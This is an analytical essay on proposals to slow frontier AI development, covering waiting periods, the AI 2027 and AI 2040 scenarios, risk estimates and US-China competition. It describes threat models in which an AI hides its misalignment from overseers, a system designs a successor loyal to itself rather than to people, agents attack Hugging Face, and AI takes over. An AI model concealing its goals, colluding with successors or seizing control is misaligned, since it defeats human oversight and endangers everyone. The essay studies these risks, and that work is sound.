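He also used his group's model to estimate how much time Amodei's measures would gain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout the takeoff period, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week pretraining delay would gain only two or three days, presumably because researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this gain.

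These figures are uncertain medians from a model whose recent forecasts of progress were too low. But if they are roughly right, neither the waiting period nor Anthropic's voluntary steps would provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Most of that time would have to come from blocking unsafe models or from limits he hasn't yet specified.

Gan's figures help explain why the two men disagree about how much time is necessary. In that model, a year of safety research removes about 64 percent of the remaining hazard. If extra research time came before the dangerous period, and systems already in use added no danger, the risk would fall like this:

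| Risk without extra time | With 1 extra year | With 2 extra years | Extra time needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.3% | 2.3 years |
| 75% | 39% | 16% | 4.8 years |

Even if two people agree about how productive safety research is, one who starts from a 10 percent risk can hope to make it small in about two years, while one who starts from 75 percent needs almost five. Both need longer if research is less productive than Gan assumes. Lifland seems to expect that it will be, since he has doubts about how quickly anyone will learn to align superintelligence.

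Others find the proposals weaker still. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts that good practices can make the risk small but doesn't really argue for it. Olle Häggström had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from very dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days after each would add at most 12 weeks, and less if other research continued during the waits.

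### Objections in Washington and Beijing

President Trump dismissed the warnings the day after Amodei's first essay. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said that "whoever wins AI wins", an assumption about the prize that makes the race dangerous in most models. Sixteen days later he signed the White House Accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China, though Amodei hadn't asked for one.

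David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the fears "a panic" in an interview described in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers product liability to government approval of models. Telling companies to slow down on their own doesn't address the competitive pressure that the signatories describe, and liability doesn't help after an extinction. But Sacks has a point that companies don't need permission to be more careful.

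Chinese critics objected to the politics of the proposal. Amodei's first essay also asked the US government not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*), and China's foreign ministry also criticized Amodei's call (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Experts interviewed by Qi (2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*) said that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China, and called for more international coordination.

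This is a bigger problem for Lifland's plan than for Amodei's, because Lifland's needs Chinese agreement. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips while negotiating with it. The restrictions could protect the lead that makes a domestic slowdown possible, but they also give Beijing a reason to treat any slowdown as a trap. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

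### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some critics think the warnings are a way to keep competitors out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic.

The best evidence for this view is a draft safety bill that Sacks says Anthropic wrote. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the bill would eventually affect much smaller startups. Small companies have less revenue to pay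 for audits, so a low threshold would favour the largest developers.

By contrast, Anthropic's version of the waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it sets the company back most when it is ahead and gives rivals time to catch up. The setback may be tiny, though. Under Gan's assumption about head starts, losing six weeks would cut a developer's odds against a given rival by about 11 percent, but losing the three days in Lifland's estimate would cut them by less than 1 percent. A later release could lose Anthropic customers even if it barely slowed the company's research.

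Self-interest also affects some claims more than others. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe that its AI will soon do the work of researchers, but it gains much less from admitting that it might lose control of that AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Trent considers such warnings part of Anthropic's marketing. That is possible, but someone who wanted to promote the company would be unlikely to resign from it. The remarks are good evidence that some insiders are sincerely afraid, though they don't show that the 10 percent estimate is accurate.

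### Surveys and the international report

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about when it would happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

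A group of 25 selected people can't show what the whole field thinks. The difference between the two groups could arise because company researchers see newer systems than academics do, but people who expect explosive progress may also be more likely to join a leading company.

In Field's earlier survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts knew the fewest such concepts. Not knowing the arguments may make people less worried, or people who find the subject silly may not read about it.

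In 2023, AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences. Seventy percent said society should prioritize AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it does now. A majority also thought that if AI did nearly all research and development, there was at least about an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

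Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey was also taken before AI agents did much research and before safety funding grew a lot, so the 70 percent might be higher or lower today.

More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. The report says AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose ineffective rules if they act early but leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. Its caution was reasonable then, but the later measurements at Anthropic make acceleration more likely, at least for the near future.

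Some researchers think the debate exaggerates the urgency. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organizations adopt new tools slowly. That would leave more time to prevent harms that depend on widespread use. Their argument is less reassuring about an intelligence explosion inside a company that builds its own AI researchers, because the company can adopt them immediately. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher's use of AI roughly quadrupled between August and November.

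### How good the forecasts have been

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that most groups had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting other kinds of events) were furthest off. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but he still predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

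This is a reason to take company leaders seriously when they say that AI research will soon be automated, and to expect less time for safety work than older surveys suggest. But 18 months is a short record, and the forecasts aren't independent. If AI advances faster than expected, benchmark scores and revenue both rise, so one surprise can make many forecasts wrong at once, and the next surprise could be a slowdown.

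Todd's scores also don't show who is right about catastrophe. A forecaster who is right about how fast AI improves can still be wrong about how hard it is to control, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Smaller predictions can help, such as Amodei's warning about the internet, whose 6 to 12 months run out between March and September 2027. If no swarm has taken over the internet by then, his fear may have been exaggerated, or developers may have prevented a takeover. Evaluators could separate these explanations by testing whether the newest agents can take over a sealed copy of part of the internet.

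## Scenarios in which lack of time or money is the main danger

A scenario tells a story in which each event leads to the next, so writing one tests whether the steps fit together. To write one about a long pause, for example, someone who proposes the pause has to decide who orders it, how inspectors check it and what happens to the idle chips in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) argues that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when people try to write a detailed story in which the proposals succeed. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) adds that a plan nobody has worked through even once is more likely to contain hidden contradictions.

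A scenario can't show that its events are likely. If it has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, all ten happen only about 11 percent of the time. Adding detail can make a scenario more convincing even though it makes the scenario less probable. A scenario with two endings is more useful because it shows what one decision would change if everything before that decision were right.

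### Speed and competition

The shortage depends on how fast AI advances and how close the rivals are. Suppose a fast takeoff lasts about a year and a slow one about ten.

If progress is fast and rivals are close, calendar time runs out first. A developer with a one-month lead could move chips to safety research within a day, but it couldn't train new researchers or finish a two-year experiment before a rival passed it. No developer can add much time alone, so all the leading developers would have to slow down together, or a government with power over them would have to slow them down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a scenario, with two strong rivals only a month behind the leader.

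If progress is fast but one developer is well ahead, it can use its lead for safety work. With a 12-month lead and a 12-month takeoff, it could spread the takeoff over 24 months and still finish at the same time as its nearest rival. The blogger Scott Alexander recommends this as a fallback if nobody achieves a global pause. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) wants careful developers to wait until their AI is on the brink of superintelligence and then "burn the lead" by using that AI for alignment research. He opposes the view that they must stop immediately whatever their rivals do. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months for a plan of this kind and says that AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome.

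If progress is slow and rivals are close, people have years to notice problems and pass laws, but safety teams may be short of money, staff and chips throughout. More groups could help in this case. Philanthropists and governments could fund outside research, universities could train researchers, and a regulator could require every developer to devote a minimum share of its resources to safety.

If progress is slow and there is no race, only neglect can cause a shortage. The developer has enough time and money for safety work, so if it does too little, its leaders must have thought the danger was small or the remaining risk worth taking. Its owners, staff or government could insist on more safety work without making it fall behind a rival. But a developer without rivals might also gain dangerous political power, which alignment research wouldn't prevent.

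People who agree that human-level AI is near still disagree about how fast progress will be. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't worried about existential risk expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. The evidence on competition is clearer. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined rivals three to nine months behind the leading company. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that when the group later graded its predictions, it found the real gap was closer to zero to two months.

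### How hard alignment is

Suppose a fast, close race leaves one year for safety work. If making AI safe takes nine months, developers finish in time without slowing down. If it takes 14 months, a leading developer willing to use up a two-month lead can just finish. If it takes two years, the leading country has to slow down all its developers for a year. If it takes seven years, rival countries need an agreement that lasts six years. If it takes sixty years, such an agreement will probably collapse first, so only a halt lasting generations would help.

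Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are close to this last view. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods or understanding. On that view, a larger safety budget at a racing company would hardly matter.

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks years could be enough time to make AI safe, but a few months probably aren't (interview in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Developers may have to stop and restart training more than once on the way to superintelligence. Safe methods may also need more compute, which would make each training run longer. Most importantly, a misaligned AI that understands its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to. OpenAI could improve its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face because it eventually noticed the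 attack, but it can't learn from a failure that stays hidden until it's too late.

He also says that most things take more than three months. That argument is weaker, because AI would do most of the research. He himself thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years, whereas people alone would probably need more than a decade.

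### The decision in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises, is the best-known scenario in which a few months decide the outcome. A fictional US company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and passes several major milestones within months of one another in 2027. By autumn its newest system, Agent-4, is doing much of the research, and staff have found evidence that it is misaligned. A Chinese rival is about two months behind when a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

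In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, with some quick fixes. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people, and AI later takes over and wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain confirms that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The company goes back to weaker models and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. The US government also gives OpenBrain much of its American competitors' compute, so the safety effort gets more chips as well as more time. China doesn't pause and ends up with a misaligned AI.

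The extra time is short, but it lets the researchers check a suspicion, discard the system and train another in a safer way. This works only because the story assumes that they notice something wrong and that a few months are enough to fix it. If Agent-4 had hidden its goals better, the committee would have had no reason to stop. The delay would only have postponed the catastrophe a little if readable reasoning hadn't helped.

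Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so the two endings aren't necessarily equally likely. The hopeful ending leaves a small group in control of superintelligence, which could be another existential catastrophe.

### The plans in AI 2040

*AI 2027* was a prediction, whereas *AI 2040* recommends a plan and compares it with four alternatives:

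- Plan A is a verified slowdown. In 2029, the United States and China declare their chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause training. Research restarts in 2030, with almost all of it made public. In 2035 developers pause again when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and they resume the climb towards superintelligence in 2040.
- Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's programme, through cyberattacks or physical ones, and spends the larger lead on safety.
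- Under Plan C, the leading company spends at least a month of its lead on safety. A variant called C+ adds domestic regulation that slows development by at least two months.
- Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1 percent of resources going to safety.
- Plan S stops frontier development indefinitely.

Hamamoto reports the authors' estimates, which come from a supplement by Eli Lifland:

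| | Time from Automated Coder to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Plan B | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+ | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Plan D | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| Plan S | no figure | no figure | no figure | no separate figure |

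The first three columns give Lifland's medians if the US attempts each plan from early 2029, and the last gives the range across five authors. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Rodriguez and Cox report slightly higher odds, 5 to 20 percent, for Plan A or something like it. They also give Kokotajlo's estimate that even Plan A has about a 15 percent chance of ending in total catastrophe.

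In these estimates, safety depends largely on things other than calendar time. Plan C lasts only about a month longer than Plan D, yet Lifland gives it a 15-point better chance of avoiding takeover. Plan B lasts at least six months longer than C+ but gains only five points. How a leader uses its time and chips apparently matters a lot, as does whether it takes the danger seriously.

More resources reduce the risk, but with steep diminishing returns. Lifland expects safety work to get about 200 researcher-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A, or 5,000 times as many, along with 200,000 times as much compute. He puts the chance of AI takeover at 75 percent under Plan D and 28 percent under Plan A. The remaining 28 percent presumably includes dangers that more research wouldn't remove, such as governments breaking the agreement.

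Under Plan A, the chance of avoiding AI takeover is also 30 percentage points higher than the chance of reaching a great future. Some of the outcomes that account for this difference may involve a dictatorship, or AI systems with values that most people would reject. Governments and the public therefore need time too.

The authors' estimates of the danger vary almost as much for a single plan as they do between plans. For Plan C, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of misaligned takeover at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put it at roughly 70. For Plan D, a full-speed race, the estimates run from 45 percent (Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Kokotajlo). Greenblatt considers Plan D safer than Lifland considers any plan except A.

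The authors think Plan S, a complete halt, might be better than Plan A, which continues development slowly. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade, after which the race would restart with less safety research done. If alignment takes ten years of work on increasingly capable systems, this is a good reason to keep developing slowly. If it takes fifty, Plan A would probably also run out of time, and its failure would leave much more capable AI in the world than the failure of a halt.

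### The example behind the 18 months and the 75 percent

The 18-month takeoff period and the 75 percent risk in Gan's model come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post about domestic regulation. The post proposes that independent assessors estimate how much existential risk each company creates every month, and that the government set a maximum.

The group supposes, "for the sake of example," that assessors expect 18 months between Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the rules in place, the risk falls to about 40 percent while the US stays ahead of China. The group says this works out to an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. It says it is very uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

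The 1 percent figure is consistent with an 18-month takeoff. Three companies that each add 0.95 percentage points of hazard a month reach a total risk of 40 percent after 18 months. At full speed, the same calculation gives 2.6 points a month for each company. If the rules stretched the takeoff to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6 points a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

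Gan attributed the whole fall from 75 to 40 percent to a 12-month pause. In the original example, the fall comes from a system of rules that would also encourage safer designs, closer monitoring and shutting down models that misbehave. Some of the benefit Gan credits to extra research time may therefore come from using that time differently, and a pause alone might achieve less.

The group admits that a 1 percent monthly limit is enormously high. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group proposes this limit because it thinks even 1 percent would be hard to stay under during an intelligence explosion, and because a slower US would eventually lose its lead.

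### How far ahead the United States is

AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead of China in AI capability. If US developers stopped, it thinks Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. This implies that Chinese progress would slow to between a third and two thirds of its present speed. A US slowdown could therefore gain about a year, or longer if China also slowed down.

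In the Forethought article *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the main US advantage is compute rather than a few months of research, and puts the compute advantage at about nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of compute at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4 to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates ten to one.

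With that advantage, the US could match Chinese research with a small fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would still have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. The advantage is smaller for individual developers. Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

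The argument has two weak points. First, China could steal an American model, so the lead is safe only if US security improves. Parrack points out that a slower pace would give companies time to improve it. Second, having nine times as many AI workers helps only while the two countries' AI is about equally capable. If a Chinese developer went through an intelligence explosion first, a large number of weaker American systems might not protect the US much.

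Larsen and Dean propose capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027, down from 64 percent at their example company. They estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In Gan's model, a cut of that size makes research about half as fast, so one would expect roughly a year's delay if the explosion were a year away at full speed.

The cap would provide money as well as time, because companies would use the freed chips for other things. In an illustration with a slightly looser cap of 20 percent, the share of compute for research that doesn't improve capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent, and the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. A leading US company under the 15 percent cap would still have about as much compute for capability research as a Chinese counterpart that used half its chips for it. Unless the Chinese company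 stole its work, the US company's lead might stop growing but wouldn't necessarily disappear.

Larsen and Dean say a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up Plan A or Plan S. AI Futures Project had already found another weakness in fixed caps, which is that they gain most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. An extra month is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. One alternative is to let companies use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier, which would slow progress more at high levels of capability.

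### The case against a race between states

The usual argument for racing is that an authoritarian rival will win if the US slows down. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, combines this with a worry about safety, saying that the greatest risks come from a tight race, so every month of lead matters. Anthropic similarly argues, in two scenarios for 2028, that the US is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its advantage in compute.

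By Lifland's estimates, racing to superintelligence is a mistake even for a purely selfish government, because a country that can't control its AI gains nothing by finishing first. A government that cares only about reaching superintelligence first and staying in control of it would have a 25 percent chance of success even if it were certain to win the race. Plan A has a 72 percent chance of avoiding takeover. If the government counts an even tie with China as half a win, Plan A is worth as much to it as a 36 percent chance of success.

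The result depends on how dangerous the race is. Greenblatt thinks racing has a 55 percent chance of avoiding takeover, and the authors' highest estimate for Plan A is 81 percent. With those figures, racing is better for that government if its chance of winning is above about 74 percent. A government that believes alignment is easy and its lead is secure may therefore be reasoning correctly if it races.

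Other dangers of a race don't depend on alignment. *AI 2040* predicts that other nuclear powers will fear economic and military domination when they see an American intelligence explosion coming, which could lead to world war. It also warns that a president or company head with an obedient superintelligence could become a dictator. Kokotajlo adds that nuclear weapons are much less dangerous to the state that owns them than AI would be, since a president can't easily use them to seize power at home. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the assumption behind the race, that whoever reaches AGI first gains a lasting strategic advantage.

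A country can protect its lead by improving security and keeping its advantage in chips, neither of which requires it to train new models as fast as possible.

### Feasibility, cheating and Chinese intentions

Critics of Plan A have mostly attacked its premises. Hamamoto describes several of these objections. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called the plan's forecast of 50 percent economic growth in one year close to "science fantasy". He may well be right, but a slowdown doesn't depend on that forecast. Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, argued that a story makes its assumptions look more coherent than they are. He also argued that the plan could expand state power and pays too little attention to Taiwan. The authors answered that the plan spreads power out and doesn't nationalize AI companies.

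To detect cheating, each government has to know where the other's chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, because sales records would help trace them and large data centres are hard to hide. A secret project with the other 1.5 percent is estimated to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, assuming nobody finds a much more efficient way to train AI. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement thinks somebody probably will, and that the plan should stop researchers from sharing such discoveries instead of making research public. Another commenter points out that if the two governments kept such a discovery to themselves, each could use it without the other knowing.

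*Introducing Plan A* considers it plausible that China would agree, because it has similar fears and would benefit from an enforced tie in a race it is losing. The split in the scenario is uneven, with 35 percent of compute and robots going to the US, 20 percent to China and 45 percent to the rest of the world. But China would still gain a great deal compared with the present nine-to-one ratio, so American politicians might be harder to persuade than Chinese ones. However, Chinese reactions to Amodei's essays suggest that Beijing would distrust any offer that came with tighter limits on chips.

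Delay also has drawbacks. IFP's list includes slower growth and later cures for disease, and *Introducing Plan A* adds the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in the meantime. *AI 2040* argues that its plan would still bring most of the growth and medical benefits quickly, since AI at the level of top experts would already be at work in the mid-2030s.

The more serious problem is that a long slowdown could end in a faster race. Chips would keep accumulating, and Kokotajlo thinks that if the agreement broke down, developers might have 10 or 100 times as much compute as when it began. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a takeoff that would have lasted 12 months would last about four months with 10 times the compute and about five weeks with 100 times. Nuclear agreements are not an encouraging precedent. New START expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with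 Iran held for only a few years.

*AI 2040* proposes that China build its new data centres in Canada and the US build its own in Mongolia, where each could destroy or seize the other's chips if the agreement failed. That would remove much of the extra compute before a race could restart. But the two governments would have to agree, while they still distrusted each other, to put a large part of their future economies within reach of a rival's army.
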